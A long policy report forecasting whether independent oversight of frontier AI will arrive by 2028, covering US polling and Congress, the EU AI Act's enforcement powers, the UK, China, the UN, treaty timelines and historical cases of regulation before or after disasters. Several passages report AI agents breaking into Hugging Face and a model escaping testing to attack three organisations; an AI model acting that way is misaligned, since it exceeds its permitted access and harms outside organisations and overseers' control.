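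Polls consistently show more support than opposition for AI regulation, though the size of the gap varies. It is hard to find a question wording that produces a majority against regulation. Navigator found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Even among people who say they love AI, 57% wanted more. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from a pollster whose results often lean Republican, put support for government regulation at nearly two thirds.

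### How much voters care

Salience means how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Support for AI regulation is high, but its salience is low by most measures. Survey results on salience depend on the question asked even more than results on support do, as the table shows.

| What the pollster asked | Poll | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| The most important issue in deciding your vote, in your own words | New York Times and Siena, October 2026 | Less than 0.5% |
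| What drove your vote, from a list | Cygnal, after the election | 1% |
| The most important problem facing the country | Reuters and Ipsos, October 2026 | 3% |
| Your top five issues for the president and Congress | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 21% |
| Whether AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in your vote | NBC exit poll, November 2026 | 56% |

The first and third figures come from *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and the second comes from *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). The figures in the table don't contradict each other, because a voter can name the cost of living as the main issue and still call AI a major factor when a pollster asks about it directly. The 56% is the least informative, because larger shares of voters named other factors, including government corruption, the cost of living and the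 Iran war (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*), and because the question combined AI with data centres.

Public opposition to data centres may not make oversight of frontier AI more likely. Seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data centre built in their own community, according to a May Gallup survey quoted in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). But people who worry about their electricity bill or the view from their house may have no opinion on whether an auditor should see a model's weights. Congress could satisfy many of them by restricting construction, without doing anything about frontier safety.

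The trend is more encouraging for supporters of regulation. The share of people placing AI among their top five priorities rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. Most of the increase came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July and during the public resignations in September. AI then ranked about level with crime and taxes, but far behind inflation at 61%. Concern could fall just as quickly if it depends on recent news.

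A small number of committed voters can still have influence. Hashim and colleagues observe that most voters have never ranked gun safety or abortion among their top five issues, yet single-issue voters on both can swing elections. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, describes politics as "stitching together intense voters". That works only if the right districts have intense voters who care about frontier safety in particular, and polls so far measure general unease better than they measure that kind of commitment.

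### From opinion to law

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared 1,779 survey questions about proposed federal policies with what the government did over the next four years. Even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. After accounting for the preferences of wealthy people and organised interest groups, the paper found that average citizens had almost no independent influence.

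Other researchers dispute the second finding. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the data and found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time. This weakens the claim that ordinary people have no influence, but it doesn't change the 43% figure.

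That figure is a useful check on the estimate of about 23% for a binding frontier AI law by the end of 2028. Support for AI regulation is roughly in the range the figure covers, so one might start near 43%. There are good reasons to go lower. The period is about two years instead of four, the president is hostile to mandatory licensing, and people usually support a general idea more than the bill that puts it into practice.

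The evidence on interest groups gives supporters of oversight more reason for hope. Gilens and Page found that organised groups, especially business groups, had substantial influence. Their measure subtracted the groups opposing a policy from those supporting it. An AI industry united against a bill would count heavily, but Anthropic funds the campaign for safeguards and Brockman funds the campaign against them, so they partly cancel each other out.

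Public attention also matters. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with state law on 39 policies and found that the two matched only about half the time, though more often on issues that attracted more attention. Attention to AI has grown from a very low level.

A popular proposal can go years without becoming law, as universal background checks for gun buyers have. Federal law requires licensed dealers to check buyers, but it generally exempts private sellers. After a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, around 90% of Americans supported checks on all sales. Four months later, a Senate amendment to extend the checks to gun shows and online sales got 54 votes but needed 60. The House passed bills for universal checks in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate passed neither.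 In 2022, after another school massacre, Congress enacted a narrower law with extra checks on buyers under 21.

Frontier AI bills face the same 60-vote requirement, and the gun case suggests that Congress would pass a modest law more easily than the one most people say they want. But the comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because a senator from a conservative state would risk less by voting for an AI bill than for background checks. Millions of committed voters oppose gun control and will punish a legislator for a single vote. Opponents of AI regulation have money and lobbyists, but there is little sign of a comparable group of voters who would abandon a senator for supporting audits.

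### The midterms as a test

The November 2026 elections tested whether voters would reward or punish politicians over AI. The clearest test came from 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and opponents of development won 40 of them. These measures isolate the issue because no candidate's party or personality affects the vote.

The congressional results are harder to interpret. Newsweek rated every member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election were AI "boosters". To judge whether being a booster hurt them, we would also need to know the share of boosters among Republicans who won. If most Republicans in competitive districts were boosters, a large Democratic victory would have removed many of them whatever voters thought about AI.

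Brent Buchanan, who heads the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said at a Newsweek event that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove votes. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, heard voters complain less about specific things AI had done than about a world changing too fast and beyond their control. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), Shakeel Hashim of the AI policy publication Transformer also concluded that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

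The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* gives AI more credit, attributing the Democratic victories partly to the party's success in using voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Before the election, technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics of Democratic advertising, ahead of crime. The House Democrats' campaign arm included AI and data centres in its published messaging guidance for almost half of the key battleground races. These choices show what strategists believed would work, which is weaker evidence than a measured effect on votes. AI probably helped Democrats a little, mainly by giving them another way to talk about costs and corruption.

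An issue can change what politicians are willing to propose even if it decides few elections. Hashim argues that the results made strong legislation much more likely, because members of Congress will fear the industry's campaign groups less and AI companies will soften their opposition before a possible Democratic presidency. He suspects that in the first few months of 2027 Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, one that requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. He also thinks Trump might sign something that would have been unthinkable a year earlier.

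Events since the election partly support him. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act and Schiff's MONITOR Act both followed within about a month. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California unveiled proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs. A state law with both features could meet the tests that SB 53 fails. It wouldn't need 60 senators or Trump's signature, although Congress could still preempt it.

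But ambitious proposals were already multiplying before the vote, so the election cannot have caused all of this. Hashim's timetable also looks too fast. The pressure to deliver something voters will notice is likely to deepen the Democrats' divisions over AI, as *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) argues. A larger majority contains more kinds of Democrat, and some will want to restrict data centres or protect jobs before they turn to audits of frontier models.

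If voters still cared as little about AI as they did in December 2025, the chance of the Senate agreeing to a House bill might be 35% instead of 45%, and the chance of that bill becoming law 55% instead of 65%. With the House figure still at 80%, the chance of a binding law by the end of 2028 would fall from about 23% to about 15%. These inputs are guesses, but it seems reasonable for public opinion to have an effect of around eight percentage points on an issue that has wide support but that few voters feel strongly about. Lobbying could matter more for whether such a law includes a power to stop a model, a detail that few voters are likely to follow.

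## Could Europe or an international body act first?

Europe has already acted. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the legal power to inspect the most capable AI models sold in the European Union and to take them off the market. Unlike any American arrangement, its regime passes all five tests of independent oversight on paper. But by early December the Commission had only asked companies questions, and its powers may not cover a model that an American company uses only in-house. The United Kingdom's testing institute cannot compel developers to cooperate, China's binding rules mostly concern content, and a treaty would almost certainly take longer than a US federal law.

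### What developers must do

Among general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates those with "systemic risk" most heavily. It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers to cover, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

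The Act itself does not require an outside evaluator, but one way to comply with it, the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice from July 2025, generally does. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and fail to find one. The second exception could matter a lot while qualified evaluators are scarce. Most leading developers signed the code, but Meta refused.

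Signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a deadline between New York's 72 hours and California's 15 days. But because the Act mainly covers harm that has already happened, some dangerous events might not trigger a report. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer may see its model help somebody work on a weapon and never learn whether harm followed.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

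The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. It postpones the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category defined by how people use a system, to December 2027 and August 2028, but does not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had concluded that the draft would not change that date either.

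The amendment strengthens the regime by giving the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules, sole authority over most AI products whose maker also built the underlying model. But it also removes the Commission's power to approve the code of practice by a formal legal act, on the grounds that such codes have "limited legal effect". Outside evaluation therefore still depends on companies agreeing to it.

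### The Commission's powers

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 200 times the maximum penalty in Illinois.

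The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules, which give the Commission unusually strong access. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators are doing.

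Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares ownership, staff or resources with AI providers, and any contracts with them over at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object to an expert, but only the Commission can end the appointment. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

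### How the Commission has used them

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received the requests.

The first real dispute concerns two sets of breaches in the summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the Office had found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Office asked for more information, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

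On 11 September, a Commission spokesman had already raised the possibility of a model recall "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January (described in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers.

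This caution is partly deliberate. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice of tool, with formal powers available when talking is not enough. Staffing is another constraint. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and it plans to have extra evaluation capacity in place by 2027.

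### Does Europe already have independent oversight?

The AI Act is binding law, and a developer can neither control nor dismiss the Commission. The Commission has a right to deep access and can stop the sale of a model, and both powers are in force. On paper, the regime therefore meets all five tests.

The main objection is that the Commission may inspect a model but does not have to. A company can launch a model in Europe without any official having examined it, because the Act requires the developer to do the evaluation. In an open letter, three civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A forecaster who wants to see an outsider test a model, not just have the right to, could reasonably refuse to count Europe yet.

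Even so, independent oversight seems to exist in law for models sold in Europe, although it has barely begun in practice. If oversight in any jurisdiction counts, this report's question would then have a partial answer. Europe's powers took effect a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach but before any publicly known incident on the scale of California's catastrophe threshold.

The Commission is also a political body that negotiates trade with the United States, and forcing a leading American model off the European market could bring retaliation. There is perhaps a 75% chance that the Commission opens formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by mid-2027, but only about a 5% chance that it forces a leading model off the European market by the end of 2028.

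### Models that stay inside an American company

The Act covers a model on sale in Europe wherever the company trained it. Whether it covers models still in the laboratory, such as OpenAI's agents, which were in internal testing when they escaped, is disputed because it exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on a Chinese business site, explains that the duties fall on a "provider", meaning a company that has placed a model on the EU market, and that the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research before that point.

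People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act requires developers to notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which suggests that some duties begin before release. This argument is fairly strong for a model the company intends to sell in Europe, but much weaker for one it keeps in the United States for its own AI research and never offers to anyone.

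According to the Huxiu analysis, American state laws go further than EU law by making large developers assess the risks of using models internally. The Commission also cannot order a laboratory in California to halt a training run. It can make the European market expensive or unavailable, which may change a company's behaviour everywhere if the company would rather keep one set of safety practices than two. But a company could release its riskiest models elsewhere first. Meta withheld some of its models from Europe in 2024, citing uncertainty over regulation.

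### The United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute is probably the strongest government testing body, but it is not a regulator. According to LawAI, it has £66 million a year, priority access to computing power and higher pay than the rest of the civil service. Developers voluntarily let the institute test models before release, so it has no binding law behind it and no power to stop a release.

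Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The government then repeatedly delayed a bill. In March 2025 the Conservative peer Lord Holmes reintroduced a separate bill that would have created an AI authority and required companies to accept accredited outside auditors. Such bills rarely become law without the government's support.

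There is an argument for leaving the institute without powers. Germany decided in June 2026 to set up a similar body, and LawAI warns that developers may refuse to share unreleased models with an institute that could pass what it learns to a regulator. That is a good reason to separate research from enforcement where access is voluntary, but a weaker one where the law compels access, as in the EU. There is perhaps a 5% chance that a British law will give a regulator the power to inspect and stop frontier models by the end of 2028.

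### China

China was early to require government checks before release. Since August 2023, binding rules have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can keep a service off the market.

The assessments mainly cover politically forbidden content, discrimination, privacy and similar harms, so a chatbot could pass them and still be dangerously good at hacking. The rules also exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the Chinese public, which leaves a gap like the one in Europe. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024, discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is non-binding guidance.

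The Huxiu analysis advises Chinese developers to monitor their models' reasoning, isolate test networks and report security incidents during training before regulators require it. China already has the institutions to extend its checks to frontier risks, and could probably do so faster than Congress could pass a bill. A regulator that answers to the Communist Party would be independent of developers but not of the state, and outsiders would struggle to tell how well it worked.

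### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel writes an annual report on the evidence, and the dialogue brings governments together, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can inspect a company or stop a model. They could still help a later treaty by giving governments a shared account of the risks, as scientific panels have done for climate change.

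The EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the American midterms, working through the UN and the G7 and G20 groups of large economies. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board, which the open letter also supports. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators agree on non-binding standards. A similar body for AI could start quickly, but each country would still have to write the standards into its own law.

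### How long treaties take

A binding treaty must be proposed, drafted, signed and ratified, and any stage can take years. The times in the table run from an early formal proposal or the start of official talks.

| Agreement | Start | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | October 1996 | March 1999 | 2.4 years |
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency | December 1953 | July 1957 | 3.6 years |
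| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | March 1985 | January 1989 | 3.8 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 | March 1975 | 6.6 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | March 1970 | 11.4 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | April 1997 | 17.1 years |
| Comprehensive nuclear test ban | January 1994 | Not in force | Over 32 years |
| Autonomous weapons | November 2013 | No agreed text | 13 years so far |

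If the two unfinished efforts are counted as the slowest, the median is about nine years. Even that is optimistic, because the list covers only well-known efforts and leaves out proposals that never reached formal talks.

The Montreal Protocol shows what an international agreement needs in order to move quickly. Negotiators finished it within a year of starting formal talks in December 1986. A few companies made most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the largest, DuPont, had come to support international limits. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and it could take effect once only 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of consumption, had ratified it. Frontier AI also has few producers. But chemical companies could develop substitutes, whereas the United States and China each see advanced AI as an irreplaceable source of military and economic power.

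Autonomous weapons are closer to AI in this respect, because the countries best able to build them have the most to lose from a ban. After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed in November 2026 to start developing rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The talks require consensus, so a single country can delay them.

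American ratification would be a further obstacle, because a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting, more than an ordinary bill does. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. None of the agreements in the table took effect within 25 months, which is roughly the time left until the end of 2028, and governments have not begun formal negotiations on a frontier AI treaty. The chance that a frontier AI treaty with inspection powers is in force by the end of 2028 is about 1%.

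## Have safety regulators usually come only after disasters?

Europe gave a regulator power over frontier AI before any AI disaster, and this has precedents. Several famous safety laws followed mass deaths, but some regulators came before a disaster, and many disasters produced no regulator. In a small set of dangerous technologies, independent oversight came before the first major disaster about half the time, though this figure is uncertain because it depends on which technologies one picks. The histories are more useful for understanding what turns a disaster into a law.

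### Laws that followed disasters

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, because the law did not require it. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the product killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because the label said "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it.

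A bill to replace the old drug law had been stalled in Congress for five years, according to the FDA. President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. The new law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it.

The aviation law took longer. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. The House had begun hearings on the federal role in aviation shortly before the collision, according to a chronology by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022). Reformers had wanted a new law since the early 1950s, but in 1957 Congress only set up a board to modernise the airways, according to the encyclopedia article *Federal Aviation Act (1958)*. Two more collisions, each between a military and a civil aircraft, followed in the spring of 1958. President Eisenhower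 signed the law creating the FAA that August, according to the agency's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*.

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Few of them were American, because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had noticed reports of side effects in Germany and kept the drug off the US market by asking its maker for more data. The maker had still given tablets to about 20,000 Americans in trials, and 17 of the women who took them while pregnant later reported having babies with deformities. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* describes how Senator Estes Kefauver alerted the press in July 1962 to revive a drug bill that was losing momentum. President Kennedy signed the bill on 10 October.

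The table adds a fourth case, the oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska.

| Disaster | Law signed | Interval | Proposals already before Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide, October 1937 | June 1938 | About 8 months | A drug bill, pending for five years |
| Grand Canyon collision, June 1956 | August 1958 | Almost 26 months | Reform proposals from the early 1950s |
| Thalidomide, danger identified November 1961 | October 1962 | About 11 months, or 3 from the first American publicity | Kefauver's drug bill |
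| *Exxon Valdez*, March 1989 | August 1990 | About 17 months | Oil-spill bills, deadlocked since 1975 |

In all four cases, Congress was already considering the problem when the disaster happened, and the disaster ended a long debate.

### Regulators that came first

The clearest American example of oversight before disaster is nuclear power. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and licensed its reactors. Critics in the 1960s thought its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should do the two jobs. President Ford signed the law creating the NRC on 11 October 1974, and the agency began work on 19 January 1975, according to its official history (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The partial meltdown at Three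 Mile Island in Pennsylvania came more than four years later.

This precedent has limits. Legislators already knew from Hiroshima what a nuclear explosion could do, so they did not have to imagine the danger from scratch. The 1973 oil crisis gave Congress another reason to reorganise the government's energy agencies. The regulator it created did not prevent the accident.

Biologists regulated recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, even earlier in the technology's life. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments because nobody knew whether the altered organisms could spread disease. Scientists agreed on precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines that banned the riskiest experiments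 and required stricter containment for more dangerous work. But the guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, and bills to extend them to private companies failed, so they never became binding law for industry.

Britain went further with embryo research. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in July 1978, and a government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a licensing body in 1984. Parliament created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority in 1990, and it gained its full powers in August 1991. The authority inspects clinics and laboratories and can revoke their licences. Working without a licence is a crime, and doctors and embryo researchers cannot chair the authority. It meets the equivalent of all five tests, and no disaster preceded it. The law came mainly from moral unease, but many scientists also wanted it because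 a bill to ban embryo research had won strong support in Parliament in 1985.

Aviation is also a partial example of regulation before disaster, although it is usually listed among the industries that waited for one. Brundage and colleagues note that industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aeroplanes could not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. The act required the Commerce Department to certify aircraft and license pilots. Many people had died in crashes by then, but airliners carried only about a dozen passengers, so no American aeroplane crash had come close to killing 50. By California's catastrophe threshold, oversight of aviation came before the first major disaster. American aviation already had a regulator when the Grand Canyon collision led to a stronger and better organised one.

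### Disasters that brought little

In 2017 hackers stole personal data on about 147 million people from Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, through a software flaw the company had not patched. The breach cost Equifax more than $1 billion. Congress held angry hearings, and in May 2018 it made credit freezes free. But it did not pass a general data security law, even though members had been introducing such bills for over a decade.

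COVID-19 killed at least seven million people. Whether the virus came from infected animals or a laboratory accident remains disputed, but the pandemic drew attention to experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. American officials tightened the conditions on such research in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for the riskiest work. Both measures worked mainly by controlling grants, as the 1976 DNA guidelines did. A bill to create an independent board that could deny federal money to high-risk research passed a Senate committee in 2024 but lapsed when that Congress ended.

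The size of a disaster is a poor predictor of the regulation that follows. American drug law changed within a year after a medicine killed about 100 people, but millions of deaths from a virus have not led to an independent regulator of dangerous research.

### The sampling problem

Famous regulators tend to have been created after disasters, but their histories don't show how often disasters lead to regulation, because they leave out the many disasters that changed little. Suppose 100 disasters lead to ten new regulators, and five more regulators appear without a disaster. Two thirds of the regulators would then have followed a disaster, but only a tenth of the disasters would have led to a regulator.

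Histories of regulation also tend to miss the disasters that regulators prevent, which makes early oversight look rarer and less useful than it is. Ballentine credits the 1938 drug law with sparing the United States a thalidomide tragedy like those in Germany and England. But the cardiologist Helen Taussig, who publicised the drug's effects in 1962, believed the American system would have approved it. At the time, a drug application succeeded automatically if the FDA did not object within a fixed period, so keeping thalidomide off the market depended a good deal on the persistence of FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey.

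The largest study to start from disasters found no sign that they bring reform. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared floods, storms and other natural hazards in 85 countries in 2007–2011 with changes in each country's policies for reducing disaster risk over the following four years. It measured the hazards by number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses, relative to each country's own past. The correlation with policy change was very weak and slightly negative. Australia's deaths from natural hazards were nearly three times its long-term average and Canada's were less than half of its own, yet policy barely changed in either country.

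About three quarters of the countries reported improvements anyway, so a reform that follows a disaster might have happened without it. The study is a limited guide to AI, though, because governments graded their own progress and four years may be too short for some reforms. A flood also has no manufacturer that Congress can question, whereas Massengill had sold the elixir and its owner denied any responsibility.

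Narrower studies do find that disasters affect policy. Inquirer's *Media coverage of disasters urges policy change* reports that, across 15 extreme weather events in the United States between 2012 and 2017, deaths and heavy media coverage made local policy changes more likely, though the changes were fairly modest. In *Do different natural hazards shape state regulations?*, Campbell and Ferreira Neto (2025) found that severe storms were associated with more restrictions in state law and that the response varied with the type of disaster. They also suggest that disasters make it easier for politicians to pass rules they wanted for other reasons.

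Laws passed after a disaster can loosen rules instead of tightening them. According to Law Street Media's *Could Mass Shootings Lead to Looser Gun Laws?*, researchers at Harvard Business School found that mass shootings led to significantly more gun legislation, but that the new laws tended to make guns easier to get. A count of laws passed after disasters would include such laws even though they don't add oversight.

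### The sample a forecaster needs

To forecast whether an independent regulator or a major disaster will come first, one needs a sample of dangerous technologies chosen before their outcomes are known. The forecaster would follow each technology until it had one or the other, and would keep those that never had either in the sample. Nobody seems to have assembled such a sample, so the table below is a rough substitute. It uses California's threshold for a disaster as far as the old records allow.

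| Technology | First major disaster | Independent oversight | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, US | Boiler explosion on the *Moselle*, 1838 | Effective federal inspection, 1852 | Disaster |
| Medicines, US | Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Safety review before sale, 1938 | Disaster |
| Consumer data, US | Equifax, 2017 | No general law | Disaster |
| Passenger aircraft, US | After 1926 | Federal certification, 1926 | Oversight |
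| Nuclear power, US | Three Mile Island, 1979, for its cost | Licensing, 1954; separate regulator, 1975 | Oversight |
| IVF and embryo research, Britain | None | Licensing authority, 1991 | Oversight |
| Recombinant DNA, US | None | Guidelines for funded laboratories, 1976 | Unresolved |
| Research on dangerous pathogens, US | Disputed | Mainly conditions on funding | Unresolved |

Oversight came before disaster in three of the six resolved cases. The count becomes four of seven if the DNA guidelines qualify as oversight, or three of seven if they are left out and COVID-19 is attributed to research. These cases were included because people remember them, and a different choice of technologies could change the result much more. Asbestos and leaded petrol would make the record look worse, but they did their harm slowly, so neither had a single disaster to count. A fair range for the base rate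 of oversight coming first is one third to two thirds.

The table also uses a loose test of independence. The Commerce Department promoted aviation while regulating it, and the Atomic Energy Commission did the same for nuclear power. Under a stricter test, aviation would probably move to the cases where regulation followed a disaster. Nuclear power would remain a case where regulation came first, but only because Congress split the commission before a major accident.

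### Why some disasters change the law

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He argued that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Officials notice a problem, specialists work on solutions that may have little to do with it, and elections and public moods change what politicians will support. A policy window is a short period when a recognized problem, an available proposal and political support coincide, so that someone can get the proposal adopted. A disaster can open the window by making a problem impossible to ignore, but it does not supply a workable proposal or the votes to pass it.

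The chance to pass a law after a disaster also fades with time. Three Mile Island came up 52 times in congressional hearings in the 1979–1980 Congress and only three times in the 1987–1988 Congress. If drafting starts after the disaster, public attention may be gone before a bill is ready.

Thomas Birkland developed the idea of a focusing event, a sudden and harmful event that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. In *After Disaster*, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After each earthquake, an organised community of scientists and engineers pressed for better policy. Hurricanes did comparable damage but had no such community, and they led to less discussion of how to prevent future losses. In a later review in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, Birkland and Schwaeble (2019) stress that focusing events work differently at different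 times and in different policy areas. Birkland's second book on the subject, *Lessons of Disaster*, argues that governments learn from an accumulation of events, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*. The aviation law fits this view, since Congress acted only after two more collisions followed the one over the Grand Canyon.

The 1938 drug law shows how much the existing proposal matters. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) examines the common story in which a tragedy outrages the public and politicians respond with regulation. A bill drafted before the Elixir Sulfanilamide tragedy shaped the law that followed. Most of that law, including its rules on cosmetics and medical devices, had nothing to do with the elixir.

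The deaths led legislators to add a general requirement for safety clearance before sale. Earlier versions of the bill lacked one and might not have stopped Massengill. According to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, an official report presented the deaths as avoidable and set out principles for a new law, and legislators then redrafted the stalled bill. Even after the deaths, apple growers, who disliked federal limits on pesticide residues, successfully lobbied for a clause in the House version that would have let any federal district court block the FDA's rules. Negotiators softened it only in the last days before passage.

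The thalidomide disaster similarly sped up a law that only partly addressed the problem. Thalidomide worked well as a sedative but was unsafe, yet the best-known change in the 1962 law required companies to prove that their drugs were effective. The law also ended automatic approval, which was relevant to thalidomide. The FDA approved about 46 new single drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year in the following decade, and critics blamed the law for holding back useful medicines.

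### The conditions for reform

Every quick success had a drafted bill, so having one looks close to necessary. It is not sufficient, as shown by Equifax and the failure to extend background checks on gun buyers after Sandy Hook. The successes seem to differ from these failures in having a cause that people accept and a remedy that obviously fits it. Nobody seriously disputed what had killed Massengill's customers, and a few tests on animals would have prevented the deaths. People still argue about where COVID-19 came from, and that dispute is an obstacle to passing a law on laboratory research.

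Disasters are also more likely to lead to regulation when their victims are easy to identify. Congress received letters and photographs of dead children in 1937, whereas most of the 147 million people in the Equifax breach never found out whether it had harmed them. Kingdon noticed that crises drove transport policy more than health policy, partly because a crash kills many people at once while illness kills them separately.

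The last condition is how hard the affected industry fights regulation. Opposition from a committed group can outlast public anger, as the gun lobby's has. Where regulators came before a disaster, the industry or profession had often decided it needed them. Airlines wanted passengers to trust aeroplanes, and British embryo researchers preferred a licence to a ban. Bills on frontier AI already exist, and AI companies are divided over them, so the prospects for regulation are better than they were for data security in 2017.

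However, oversight that came before a disaster was seldom quick. Britain had no working IVF authority until 13 years after the first IVF birth, and American nuclear power had licensing for about 20 years before it had a separate regulator. The base rate of one third to two thirds is based on periods about this long. It is much weaker evidence about the two years to the end of 2028, and it is not a reason to raise the low estimates for a federal law in that period.

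## Would an AI incident short of catastrophe bring oversight?

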